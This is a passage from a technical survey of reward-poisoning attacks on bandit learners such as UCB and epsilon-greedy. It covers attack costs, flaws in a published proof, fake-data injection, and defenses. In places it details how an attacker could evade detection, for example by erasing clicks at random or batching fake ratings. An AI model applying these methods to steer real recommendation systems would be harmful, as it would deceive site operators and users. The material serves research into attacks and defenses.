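Much of the improvement over the 2018 attack, a factor of more than 50 at low noise, comes from the margin that the older attack used. At $\sigma=0.1$, the older attack's cost rose from 23.6 to 247.3 as the gap rose from 0.1 to 2, or by about 118 per unit of gap. Each pull of the other arm adds the gap to the attack cost once, so UCB must have pulled that arm about 118 times. A margin equal to $\sigma$ would produce roughly that many pulls. With the margin that suits a million rounds, about 0.79, the 2018 attack would have had a cost of only about 4.8 for a gap of 1. Zuo's attack has a cost of 2.4, which is still half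 of that, and its attacker doesn't have to know the horizon.

### When the recorded rewards must stay in range

In all the $\sqrt{\log T}$ attacks, the attacker pushes an arm's average as low as necessary. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who must keep altered rewards between 0 and 1, like the genuine ones. It proves that UCB then explores every arm a minimum number of times, whatever the attacker does.

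Their version of UCB has a bonus of $\sqrt{8\log t/N_i}$. In the second half of a run of $t$ rounds, an arm with fewer than $\log(t/2)$ pulls scores more than $\sqrt8\approx2.83$, even if all its recorded rewards are 0. An arm with more than about $8\log t$ pulls scores less than 2, even if all its recorded rewards are 1. The learner therefore has to return to the neglected arm, and by round $t$ it has pulled every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times, provided that $t/(\log t)^2\ge36K^2$. With two arms, this condition holds from about round 12,900, and each arm gets at least 16 pulls over ten million rounds.

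An attacker who changes rewards by at most $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ in total, for a fixed $\epsilon>0$, has to spread that total over at least about $\log T$ rewards. This shifts an arm's average by less than its exploration bonus, so UCB still finds the best arm and its regret stays below order $T$. A successful attack therefore needs a total change of essentially order $\log T$. Replacing every non-target reward with 0 achieves this, with an expected total change of order $K\log T/\mu_K^2$, as long as the target's mean $\mu_K$ is positive. Attacks that need a smaller total change depend on rewards that no reader could produce, so they aren't available on a site that records only valid clicks.

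Zeng and colleagues prove a similar bound on the number of fake records an attacker must add before the learner starts. If the target's true mean is a fixed distance above the bottom of the valid range, keeping UCB on the target in every round takes at least order $K\log T$ records. This number rises as the target's mean gets closer to the bottom, reaching $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ for a target at the very bottom.

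For adversarial bandits, where the learner receives losses, Ma and Zhou show that an attack that has to work on every learner with regret of order $T^a$ must change the losses by a total of at least order $T^a$. They show this with Exp3, a standard algorithm for that setting. If Exp3 starts with equal probabilities and uses a learning rate of $b/\sqrt T$, it pulls an arm at least $T/K-b\sqrt T\,L$ times in expectation, where $L$ is the arm's total loss. To reduce those pulls to a vanishing share, the attacker has to raise $L$ to order $\sqrt T$. The lower bound matches the total change made by their attack when the target arm's loss stays below 1 by a fixed amount. In the general case, their attack can require a total change of up to order $T^{(1+a)/2}$, so a gap remains.

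### Costs by algorithm

The table leaves out constants and factors of $\log\log T$. The lower bounds in the first five rows are for two arms with a gap of $\Delta$.

| Learner and setting | Cost of attack | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, fixed margin of order $\sigma$ (Jun and colleagues) | $\sum\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\log T$ | $\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| UCB, $T$ known (Jun and colleagues) | $\sum\Delta_i+K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ |
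| UCB, anytime (Zuo) | $\sum\Delta_i+K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Thompson sampling, anytime (Zuo) | $\sum\Delta_i+K\sqrt{\log T}+K(\sigma+1)\sqrt{\log K}$ | $\Delta+\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon_t=cK/t$ (Jun and colleagues) | $\sum\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ | $c\,\Delta\log T$ |
| UCB, recorded rewards in $[0,1]$ (Rangi and colleagues) | $K\log T$ | $\log T$ |
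| UCB, valid fake records added beforehand, target well above the bottom (Zeng and colleagues) | $K\log T$ records | $K\log T$ records |

No later work appears to have improved on Zuo's rates for unlimited perturbations. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues still cited them as near-optimal, with matching lower bounds. A factor of $\log\log T$ still separates the anytime attacks from the lower bounds. Zuo suggests that this factor comes from not knowing $T$, but the lower bounds also cover attackers who know $T$, so they can't show whether an anytime attacker can avoid it.

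## Must the attacker know which algorithm it faces?

The attacks that change rewards the least each exploit one learner's rule. For example, the attacker calculates the margin against UCB from the formula for UCB's bonus. But an attacker who intercepts rewards in a data pipeline may not know which algorithm receives them. The oracle attack works on any learner with logarithmic regret if the attacker knows the gaps. Liu and Shroff tried to remove that condition by having the attacker estimate the gaps during the attack. They call their method *adaptive attack by constant estimation* (ACE) and claim that it can hijack any bandit algorithm.

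### Subtracting an upper bound on the gap

The ACE attacker keeps its own record of every arm's pre-attack mean. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker subtracts

$$\alpha_t=\Bigl[\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K^0(t)+\beta(N_i(t))+\beta(N_K(t))\Bigr]_+.$$

The difference between the two means estimates how much better arm $i$ is than the target. The confidence widths cover the error in each mean, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the attacker never subtracts less than the gap. It also never subtracts much more:

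$$\Delta_i\;\le\;\alpha_t\;\le\;\Delta_i+2\beta(N_i(t))+2\beta(N_K(t)).$$

The attacker can compute the formula without knowing how the learner chooses arms. It needs only the genuine rewards, the pull counts, $K$, $\sigma$ and its chosen $\delta$.

Liu and Shroff's Theorem 4 takes $\delta<1/2$ and a learner whose regret is $O(\log T)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It states that with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the learner pulls the target $T-o(T)$ times, at an attack cost of

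$$O\Bigl(\sum_{i<K}\bigl(\Delta_i+4\beta(1)\bigr)\log T\Bigr).$$

The proof first bounds how often the learner pulls non-target arms. The attacker always subtracts at least the gap, so the target looks best, and a learner with logarithmic regret pulls each other arm only about $\log T$ times. Each perturbation is at most $\Delta_i+4\beta(1)$, because the widths are largest after one pull. Multiplying this maximum by the number of pulls bounds the total perturbation.

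The 2018 attacks by Jun and colleagues set the post-attack mean, so any excess subtracted on one pull reduces what the attacker has to subtract on the next. The ACE attacker subtracts its full estimate every time, regardless of the post-attack mean. The table applies both attacks to the noiseless epsilon-greedy example, with a gap of 1, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.025$.

| Round | Perturbation, 2018 attack | Recorded mean of the other arm | Perturbation, ACE | Recorded mean of the other arm |
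|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.668 | −0.668 | 1.668 | −0.668 |
| 20 | 0.782 | −0.225 | 1.376 | −0.522 |
| 1,000 | 0.669 | −0.039 | 1.247 | −0.430 |
| Total | 3.118 | | 4.291 | |

ACE pushes the other arm further below the target than necessary. Epsilon-greedy explores at random anyway, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra distance.

### The proof doesn't cover the drift

Liu and Shroff show that the learner ends up on the target by reusing their argument for the constant attack. Under that attack, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with lower means.

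Under ACE, the attacker subtracts less as its estimates improve, so an arm's recorded rewards drift upwards from pull to pull. Each perturbation also depends on earlier rewards, so the recorded rewards aren't independent. A regret guarantee for independent draws from fixed distributions doesn't apply to such data, and the proof has no step that deals with the difference.

The drift matters because it carries the other arm towards the target. The oracle attack keeps every non-target arm at least $\xi$ below the target, while ACE has no such fixed distance. With noiseless rewards, an arm that the learner has pulled $n$ times trails the target by roughly the average of $\beta(1),\dots,\beta(n)$. For large $n$ that average is close to $2\beta(n)$, or about $4\sigma\sqrt{\log n/n}$. UCB's bonus for the arm is $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/n}$. The learner therefore keeps returning to the arm until

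$$4\sqrt{\log n}>3\sqrt{\log t},\qquad\text{that is, until } n>t^{9/16}.$$

So UCB pulls the non-target arm about $T^{9/16}$ times, up to constants and slower-growing factors, rather than $\log T$ times. Noise in the rewards doesn't change this rate. The attack still succeeds, since $T^{9/16}/T$ goes to zero, but its total change to the rewards grows much faster than the bound in Theorem 4.

In the noiseless problem with a gap of 1, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, where the learner pulls the target first, UCB under ACE pulls the other arm about 30 times in 10,000 rounds, 130 times in 100,000 and 550 times in a million. This is already faster than logarithmic growth, which would add the same number of pulls with each tenfold increase in rounds.

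A UCB learner with a wider bonus defeats ACE altogether. Rangi and colleagues analyze the version with a bonus of $\sqrt{8\log t/N_i}$ for rewards between 0 and 1. Such rewards have $\sigma=1/2$, so this bonus is about $5.7\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$, which is more than the $4\sigma\sqrt{\log n/n}$ by which the other arm trails. With two arms, the scores balance only when

$$5.7\left(\frac1{\sqrt{N_1}}-\frac1{\sqrt{N_2}}\right)=4\left(\frac1{\sqrt{N_1}}+\frac1{\sqrt{N_2}}\right),$$

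where arm 2 is the target. The other arm's share of the rounds then settles near 3%, and the attacker has to pay for every one of those pulls. This learner has logarithmic regret on every clean problem, yet ACE can't control it at a sublinear cost.

A learner can also detect the drift. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes that after each pull the learner draw an interval of $\pm\beta(N_i)$ around the arm's recorded mean. If the rewards all come from one distribution, the true mean lies in every interval with probability at least $1-\delta$. If no single number lies in all of them, the learner declares an attack. In the noiseless example, this happens at about the other arm's 17th pull.

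A learner could run UCB until this test raises an alarm, then pick arms at random from then on. Without an attack, the alarm almost never goes off, so the learner has logarithmic regret with high probability, as Theorem 4 requires. Under ACE, with two arms, it ends up pulling the target only half the time. This learner is impractical because random choice also gives linear regret, but it shows that the theorem's assumption is too weak to imply its conclusion.

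The attacker can fix part of the problem by adding a constant $\xi$ to its estimate. Each non-target arm then stays a fixed distance below the target, and UCB goes back to pulling those arms about $\log T$ times. Rangi and colleagues report a similar attack that subtracts about twice the estimated gap. This leaves a better arm about as far below the target as it was above, but the attacker must alter many rewards when some arm's mean is close to the target's. Neither change makes the recorded rewards independent draws, so a guarantee for every learner needs a different attack.

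### The experiment

Liu and Shroff ran ACE on two arms with normally distributed rewards and $\sigma=0.1$. The target arm's mean was 0, and they varied the other arm's mean. They attacked epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, UCB and Thompson sampling, in 100 trials of 100,000 rounds each. For comparison, they ran the 2018 attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB, with $\delta=0.05$ and a margin equal to $\sigma$, the choice for an attacker who doesn't know $T$.

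ACE made all three learners pull the target arm a number of times that grew linearly with the number of rounds. Its total change to the rewards was slightly larger than the 2018 attack's against epsilon-greedy and much larger against UCB. ACE also had to change rewards more against UCB than against the other two learners, which Liu and Shroff attribute to UCB continuing to explore arms that look worse.

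In the noiseless calculation for UCB, with a gap of 1 and these settings, the 2018 attacker subtracts 3.45 once, and UCB doesn't return to the arm before the experiment ends. The ACE attacker subtracts 1.62 on the arm's first pull, which keeps UCB away until about round 165. By round 100,000, the ACE attacker has subtracted about 140 in total. In noisy trials, UCB sometimes returns sooner under the 2018 attack as well, so the ratio between the two attackers' average totals would be smaller than in this calculation.

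An attacker that knows it faces UCB can greatly reduce its total manipulation of rewards by changing them more than necessary early on, but knowing that it faces epsilon-greedy helps little.

Liu and Shroff take the results as confirming Theorem 4, including its logarithmic attack cost. A run of 100,000 rounds shows that ACE works on these learners, but not that it works on every learner. For UCB, the formula suggests that the attack cost grows faster than logarithmically.

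### Does every good learner fall?

Liu and Shroff conclude that no stochastic bandit algorithm is both good and robust to online poisoning. Their proof is flawed, but a better argument that doesn't involve drift supports the same conclusion.

Suppose 10% of the news site's readers would click the flood report and 5% the celebrity item, but an attacker erases every click on the flood report. On a second version of the site, there is no attacker, nobody wants to read about the flood, and 5% still click the celebrity item. The records from the two sites follow the same distribution, so the learner must behave the same way on both. Any learner with low regret on the clean site shows the celebrity item nearly always, so it also does this on the poisoned site, where the flood report is the better choice. A learner that resisted the attack would have to do badly on the clean site.

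For rewards between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues show that replacing every non-target reward with 0 works on far more learners than UCB. The attacker needs no estimates and no knowledge of the algorithm. Suppose that the learner's regret on clean problems is of order

$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{(\log T)^a}{(\mu^*-\mu_i)^b},\qquad a,b\ge1.$$

After the attack every non-target arm is $\mu_K$ worse than the target, so the expected number of non-target pulls, and with it the expected attack cost, is at most of order

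$$\frac{(K-1)(\log T)^a}{\mu_K^{\,b+1}}.$$

The extra power of $\mu_K$ comes from converting regret into pulls.

Against UCB on the two-article site, this attacker erases at most 4,970 clicks in expectation over a million showings. The bound is the same as the oracle attacker's, even though this attacker knows neither article's click-through rate.

When rewards have no known limits, the two-sites argument still works if the attacker knows the gaps or an upper bound on them. It also extends beyond logarithmic regret. If a learner has $o(T)$ regret on every clean problem, that regret bound again limits how often it pulls non-target arms, so an attack can succeed at a cost of $o(T)$.

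Ma and Zhou reach the same conclusion for learners with low regret on adversarial bandits. Drift is not a problem there because those learners' guarantees already cover losses that change over time. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) claims that an attacker who knows neither the learner nor the environment can attack any no-regret learner in reinforcement learning, where a choice can also affect the situations the learner meets later.

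All of this requires a strong attacker, who sees the chosen arm before deciding on the perturbation. Only the non-target pulls that actually happen add to this attacker's cost. A weak attacker would have to prepare a perturbation for the flood report in every round, in case the site showed it. If every prepared perturbation counts towards the cost, as it does for Lykouris and colleagues, the total is linear in $T$. Liu and Shroff use this difference to explain why they found no robust learner, although Lykouris and colleagues could build one.

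### The same weakness at different prices

A budget that is enough against one learner may not be enough against another. A learner's regret gives an upper bound on the budget the attacker needs, but the minimum can be well below that bound, as Zuo's attack on UCB shows. For epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon_t=cK/t$, the minimum is itself of order $\log T$.

An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm also can't rely on a budget set at a large multiple of $\log T$. By Zuo's lower bound for two arms, controlling epsilon-greedy requires a budget of at least $c\,\Delta\log T/6$ once $T$ is large enough. An attacker with a budget of $B\log T$ therefore fails against a learner with $c>6B/\Delta$, even though that learner's regret can still be logarithmic. The constant hidden in the $O(\log T)$ depends on the learner, so an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can't calculate the budget it needs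 in advance.

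## What do the attacks assume, and what happens when an assumption fails?

The 2018 attacks assume that the attacker sees each of the learner's choices before acting and can change every reward by any amount, and that the learner never checks its data. One of the three referees of the paper by Jun and colleagues asked why an attacker could manipulate rewards arbitrarily, and in which real settings this would be possible. All three asked how a learner might defend itself. Later papers have relaxed the assumptions, mostly one or two at a time.

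### Acting before the learner chooses

An attacker gains little from seeing which arm UCB chose, because UCB makes no random choices and anyone who knows its rule and the rewards it has received can calculate the next arm. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, so a weak attacker who can't predict the arm and prepares a perturbation for every round needs a total perturbation proportional to $T$.

Xu, Kumar and Abernethy (2021), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, avoid this by attacking only at the start. Their attacker never sees which arm the learner pulls. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and the cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes any arm's reward, whether or not the learner pulls that arm. The attack has three phases:

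1. The attacker sets every arm's reward to 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner keeps trying them all and collects many zeros from each.
2. The attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and all others to 0.
3. The attacker stops.

In their simulation, the better arm had a mean of 0.9, the target had a mean of 0.8, and the run lasted 50,000 rounds. Against UCB, 100 rounds of attack were enough, 34 in phase one and 66 in phase two. Their version of UCB adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\log T/N_i}$ to each arm's average. Phase one gives each arm 17 zeros, so the better arm has an average of 0 and a score equal to its bonus, $\sqrt{10.82/17}\approx0.798$. Phase two raises the target's average to about 0.795, close to its true mean. Genuine rewards then hold that average near 0.8, and the target's own bonus keeps its score above 0.798 for the rest of the run. UCB therefore never pulls the better arm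 again, so it can't correct its estimate of that arm's mean.

In general, phase one has to last until every arm has received about $\log T/\mu_K^2$ zero rewards, because a non-target arm's bonus has then fallen to the target's true mean. Phase one therefore takes $O(K\log T/\mu_K^2)$ rounds, and with probability at least $1-1/T$, UCB pulls the target in all but $O(K\log T/\mu_K^2)$ rounds. Thompson sampling has a bound of the same order.

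Epsilon-greedy needs a longer attack because exploration keeps bringing in genuine rewards after the attacker has stopped. With a fixed exploration rate $\varepsilon$, each arm collects about $T\varepsilon/K$ genuine rewards. To hold an arm's average below $\mu_K$, phase one must supply up to $1/\mu_K$ times as many zeros, so the number of corrupted rounds is of order $T\varepsilon/\mu_K+K$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, this is of order $T^{2/3}/\mu_K$. In the simulation, the attacker changed the rewards in 300 rounds, and afterwards the learner pulled the better arm only when exploring.

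The attacker needs to know the learner, the horizon and the target arm's mean reward. Xu and colleagues also describe a version that estimates this mean during phase one, with an attack cost of the same order.

They prove a broader result about learners that use only each arm's average and pull count. If such a learner has sublinear regret without an attack, an observation-free attack can give it linear regret on some bandit problem. Exp3, an algorithm for adversarial bandits, is not in this class and resists the attack. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ even if an opponent sets all the rewards in advance. Changing $C$ rounds alters any arm's total reward by at most $C$, so Exp3's regret on the true rewards is at most order $\sqrt T+2C$, which is sublinear if $C$ is. The attacker studied by Ma and Zhou can control Exp3 only because it sees the chosen arm and only changes to that arm's reward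 count toward the size of the attack.

### Rewards that have to be valid

Jun and colleagues acknowledged that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. Examples of such rewards are whether a reader clicks and a film rating of one to five stars.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker sets every non-target reward to 0. A non-target arm's average is then exactly 0, so UCB returns to it only while its bonus exceeds the target's score. If the target's average equals its mean and its own bonus is negligible, this requires

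$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{N_i}}>\mu_K,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N_i<\frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{\mu_K^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1/2$ and a million rounds, UCB pulls each non-target arm about 120 times if the target's mean is 0.5, and about 12,400 times if it is 0.05. The target's mean now has the same role as the margin in the 2018 attack, but the attacker can't choose it.

On the two-article news site, this attacker has to erase about 1,240 clicks on the flood report to promote the celebrity item. Leaving some of those clicks in place would set the attacker back, because UCB would then show the flood report more often. An attacker who could change a reward by any amount needed only one change, of 14.6.

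An attacker who observes nothing would have to suppress all clicks for about the first 24,900 readers, then report a click on every showing of the celebrity item for about another 650. This would erase or invent about 2,500 clicks in the rewards the learner receives, twice as many as an attacker who watches would need. The missing clicks in the first phase would look just like a fault in the click recorder.

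The 2018 attack on epsilon-greedy is weakened much less. It requires the flood report's average to be $2\beta(N_K)$ below the celebrity item's, which would mean a negative average until the celebrity item has had about 20,000 showings. Until then, the attacker can erase every click on the flood report, and an average of zero is enough to keep it from being chosen in exploitation rounds once the celebrity item has had a click. Later, the attacker can let clicks through whenever the average stays low enough. With $c=1000$, the total perturbation over a million readers is still about 420, because exploration spreads it over so many showings that no single perturbation needed to be large.

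Attacking UCB this way stops working when the target is very unpopular. The film that Zeng and colleagues promoted in *Beyond Reward Suppression* had a mean of 11/669, or 0.016. The formula gives about 115,000 pulls for each of its nine rivals, more than a million in total. When the target's own bonus is included, the scores balance at about 53,000 pulls per rival, which together make up 48% of the rounds. This explains why UCB kept choosing other films nearly half the time when the attacker could only lower valid ratings.

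### Adding records instead of editing them

Someone who wants to promote a restaurant on a review site can open fake accounts but can't change other customers' ratings. In their 2025 paper on fake data injection, Zeng and colleagues study this kind of attacker, which leaves genuine records alone and adds fake ones, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the valid range. The learner treats a fake record like any other, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to the arm's pull count and advances the round counter. Unlike the 2018 attacker, this one can give feedback on any arm at any time.

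Fake bad ratings do two jobs at once. They lower the rival's average, and because they count as pulls, they also shrink its bonus. The attack on UCB waits until a non-target arm has $\log T/\delta_0^2$ genuine pulls, where $\delta_0$ is a parameter that the attacker chooses. It then adds enough records with the lowest valid reward to bring the arm's average down to

$$\hat\mu_K-2\beta(N_K)-3\sigma\delta_0.$$

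The arm's bonus can't exceed $3\sigma\delta_0$ until round $\exp(N_i\delta_0^2)$. The wait has made $N_i$ large enough that this round comes after round $T$, so with high probability UCB doesn't return to the arm during the run.

If $r_{\min}$ is the lowest valid reward and $\ell_K$ is the level in the formula above, the number of fake records for arm $i$ is about

$$\frac{\hat\mu_i-\ell_K}{\ell_K-r_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\log T}{\delta_0^2}.$$

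This is of order $\log T$ for a fixed problem, but it grows without limit as $\ell_K$ approaches the bottom of the range.

A site might notice hundreds of one-star ratings arriving at once. A second version of the attack therefore adds at most $f$ fake records per arm in a batch and waits between batches. Each batch has to push the arm's score low enough to keep UCB from choosing it until the next batch arrives. Zeng and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for both versions. They also show that a more natural-looking mixture of fake ratings works if its average is low enough, though it takes more records than using only one-star ratings.

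The paper's formal theorems assume that $r_{\min}\le\mu_K-3\beta(1)-3\sigma\delta_0$. Clicks with $\sigma=1/2$ can never satisfy this, because $3\beta(1)$ alone is more than 3. A weaker condition in the paper requires only that $\ell_K$, calculated from the data so far, be above $r_{\min}$ when the attacker adds the records. Clicks can meet this condition, but not always soon enough. On the two-article site, it again requires about 20,000 showings of the celebrity item. Without an attack, UCB would show that item only about 10,000 times in a million showings, so an attacker who insisted on the guarantee would never start.

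The experiments used ten films from the MovieLens dataset, with the least popular as the target. Each genuine rating was a random 0 or 1 with the film's average as its mean. With $\sigma=1/2$, $\delta_0=0.2$, batches of at most ten and a million records, both versions made UCB choose the target 99.68% of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Nearly all of the other 0.32% comes from the initial wait, when the nine rivals each received 346 genuine pulls, about 3,100 rounds in total. UCB never chose a rival again after the first fake records for it arrived.

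For comparison, Zeng and colleagues added the same number of fake records at random times, and UCB chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds. Presumably the scattered records never pushed a rival low enough to stop UCB from collecting genuine ratings, and those ratings diluted the fake ones.

The same dilution can happen even if the attacker makes no mistakes, because diners also review restaurants that the site never recommended to them. If such reviews of a rival keep arriving at a steady rate, the number of fake reviews may also have to grow in proportion to $T$. The model also leaves out user identities, which a real site would probably check first when looking for fake accounts.

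### Known noise, immediate updates and fixed means

Jun and colleagues assume that both sides know $\sigma$, but the attacker only needs an upper bound on the noise. If the attacker's value of $\sigma$ is too high, the confidence widths still hold, and the allowances are larger than necessary. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma=1/2$ is always safe. If the value is too low, the proof fails because the averages may fall outside their confidence widths more often than $\delta$ allows. To tune the margin to the horizon against UCB, the attacker also needs to know the constant in the learner's bonus. With any fixed positive margin, the attack succeeds without this knowledge, but the attacker can't predict how much it will have to change the rewards in total.

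The proofs assume immediate updates, since each choice depends on the averages after the latest perturbation. MSN's system, however, waited ten minutes before passing on a reward. Suppose the learner acts on records that are $D$ rounds old, and the attacker alters them in order as they arrive. This delay changes almost nothing for epsilon-greedy, because the target had the highest average at the end of every earlier round. It therefore also has the highest average in the old data, once those data include every arm.

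UCB can pull a non-target arm up to $D$ more times before it receives the perturbed reward that should have stopped it, so the bound of $2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T$ pulls rises by roughly $D$. For a fixed $D$, the bound still grows at the same rate with $T$, but the attacker loses the advantage of perturbing rewards when the arm has been pulled only once or twice. On the news site, if the observed averages equal the true means, the smallest total perturbation that stops UCB from choosing the flood report rises from under 6 after one showing to about 226 after 1,000.

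To keep control, the attacks need the target arm's true mean to stay fixed, but not the other arms' means. The attacker sets the other arms' recorded averages directly, so a change in their true means affects only the total perturbation. But if readers tire of the celebrity item, its average can fall further than the allowance covers, and the learner goes back to the flood report. When the attacker sees that pull, it can lower the flood report's average again. For the epsilon-greedy learner on the news site, the allowance at the end of a million rounds is 0.008. If the attacker can subtract any amount, a fall of 0.02 in the celebrity item's average would cause about three extra showings of the flood report and add about 144 to the total perturbation.

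Learners designed for reward means that change over time are harder to control, because many of them discard old records, including those the attacker perturbed early on. A learner that keeps only the last $W$ rounds and retries any arm missing from them pulls every arm at least about $T/W$ times over $T$ rounds, so for a fixed $W$ the target's share of the rounds can't approach one.

### When the learner checks its data

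The attack on UCB leaves one reward far outside the normal range, which a simple check would catch. Wang and colleagues propose a homogeneity test that also catches subtler changes. It raises an alarm when no single value lies in all of an arm's confidence intervals.

Both 2018 attacks fail this test in the noiseless examples with a gap of 1 and $\sigma=0.1$. Under the attack on UCB, the other arm's recorded average drops from 1 to −0.725 at its second pull. The intervals around these averages, 0.69 to 1.31 and −0.98 to −0.47, don't overlap, so the test detects the attack immediately. The attack on epsilon-greedy goes undetected until the third pull, in round 1,000. By then the average has risen from −0.668 to −0.039, and the first and third intervals no longer overlap.

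Wang and colleagues also show that whether an attack on these learners can escape the test depends on the first reward, $r_1$, from the first arm the learner pulls, assuming that this arm isn't the target. The arm's later averages can't fall below about $r_1-\beta(1)$ without raising an alarm. If this limit is higher than the target's mean, the arm keeps looking better than the target, and an undetected attack fails with high probability. If the limit is lower, they give an attack that succeeds with high probability while changing the rewards by a total of order $\log T$. The attacker holds the first arm's average at the lowest value the test allows. It subtracts a fixed amount from every reward of each other non-target arm, so that the arm's recorded rewards look like independent draws from one distribution.

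The attacks assume that the attacker can't control the first reward, $r_1$. This is reasonable when rewards have no known bounds, because the attacker hasn't yet seen any rewards and can't tell how low $r_1$ would need to be.

The test therefore protects the learner mainly when the first arm is much better than the target. With two arms and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is about $3.1\sigma$. If the gap is $10\sigma$, as in the noiseless examples, the first reward almost never allows a stealthy attack. If the gap is $\sigma$ and the noise is normal, the first reward allows one about 98% of the time.

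The test offers no protection when rewards are clicks. Safety requires $r_1-\mu_K>\beta(1)$, but the left side can't exceed 1 because clicks are 0 or 1, and with $\sigma=1/2$, $\beta(1)$ is more than 1 for any $\delta$ up to 1/2. An attacker who replaces every non-target reward with 0 from the first pull, as Rangi and colleagues propose, never triggers the alarm because every interval is centred on 0.

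An editor might still wonder why 12,000 readers in a row didn't click on the flood report. The attacker could instead erase each click on it with probability 3/4. The records would then be statistically identical to those of an article that 2.5% of readers click, so no statistical test on them could tell the difference. If observed click rates equaled their expected values, UCB would show the flood report up to about 50,000 times in a million, and the attacker would erase about 3,700 clicks, three times as many as before.

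In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, Wang and colleagues found that the test usually detected the 2018 attack on UCB, while their own attack went undetected. The set-up favored detection because they drew the arms' means from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and set the noise to 0.1, which made most gaps many times larger than the noise. Their epsilon-greedy learner is also an odd choice for this purpose. With 10 arms and $\varepsilon_t=\min\{1,5000/t\}$, it explores in about 85% of its 10,000 rounds, so no attack could make it choose the target most of the time.

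### When the arms are related

The attacks also rely on each arm having a separate average, but many practical systems predict rewards from features that arms share. Suppose a learner assumes that clicks are proportional to headline size, and the target is an article with a small headline. If the learner shows the target nearly all the time, it can estimate from the target's genuine clicks how many clicks each unit of headline size brings. It then predicts that a headline twice as large would get twice as many. The attacker can't prevent this without altering the target's own rewards in a large share of the rounds.

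*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to linear Markov decision processes, where choices also affect later situations and both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test is whether some set of false reward parameters would make the target behavior best by a positive margin while leaving the rewards for that behavior unchanged. If none exists, forcing the target behavior on a standard learning algorithm requires total changes to the rewards proportional to $T$. With a single step per episode, the test reduces to an earlier condition for linear bandits. In a plain bandit, every arm has its own parameter, so the attacker can lower one without changing the rest.

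### Has anyone attacked a real system?

There seems to be no published case of these attacks on a deployed bandit, though a company whose bandit had been poisoned might choose not to disclose it. Jun and colleagues called their tests "toy experiments", and the later attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy were also simulations. The MovieLens tests used average ratings from real viewers, but the rewards were random draws and no recommendation site was involved.

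Work from 2026 on related systems doesn't show whether these attacks succeed under real-world conditions. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) poisons the rewards of a learning controller for a wireless network, but only in simulation. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their predictions on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested a navigation agent under real-world conditions and reported attack success rates of up to 89.4% at a poisoning ratio of 15%. But that attack plants a hidden trigger during training and then shows it to the agent's sensors, which is quite different from steering a bandit through its rewards.

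The best-documented real manipulation is buying reviews, as when Amazon sellers offered refunds for five-star ratings. Fake data injection is the attack model closest to this. The attacker needs no access to the site's internal systems, but nobody has yet shown that the attack works against a bandit whose operators look for fake accounts.

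## Can a learner be built to resist?

A learner can defend itself far better against a weak attacker, who must commit to the perturbations before seeing the chosen arm, than against the strong attacker that Jun and colleagues studied. Choosing arms at random hides the next choice from a weak attacker but not from a strong one, who sees the chosen arm before perturbing the reward.

### Hiding the choice of arm

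Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, gave the first algorithms for resisting a weak attacker. This attacker knows the reward each arm would give and the probability that the learner will pull it, but not which arm the learner will pull. The total corruption $C$ is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward in that round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm.

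Randomness is essential to resisting these attacks, because an attacker can predict which arm UCB will pull next. Elimination algorithms are also predictable, since they pull all arms in turn and permanently drop any that look clearly worse. Corrupting the first $O(\log T)$ rounds can make such a learner drop the best arm.

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel and randomly choose which one acts in each round. A copy that acts with probability $p$ receives, on average, a fraction $p$ of the total corruption $C$. If $p=1/C$, its expected share is 1, which has little effect on it. Copies that seldom act learn slowly but reliably, and when one of them drops an arm, every copy that acts more often drops it too. The learner doesn't need to know $C$. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order $KC\sum_i 1/(\mu^*-\mu_i)$, summed over the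 arms worse than the best.

In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) reduced the corruption's effect on regret to a separate term of order $KC$. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an arm. It works in epochs of increasing length and pulls arms less often if they looked worse in the previous epoch. It ignores estimates from before that epoch, so early corruption loses its influence.

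Suppose an epoch has $N$ rounds and the learner pulls arm $i$ in each with probability $n_i/N$. If the attacker alters that arm's rewards by $C_m$ in total, the pulls catch about $(n_i/N)\,C_m$ of it. Spread over $n_i$ pulls, this shifts the arm's average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\cdot\frac{n_i}{N}\,C_m=\frac{C_m}{N}.$$

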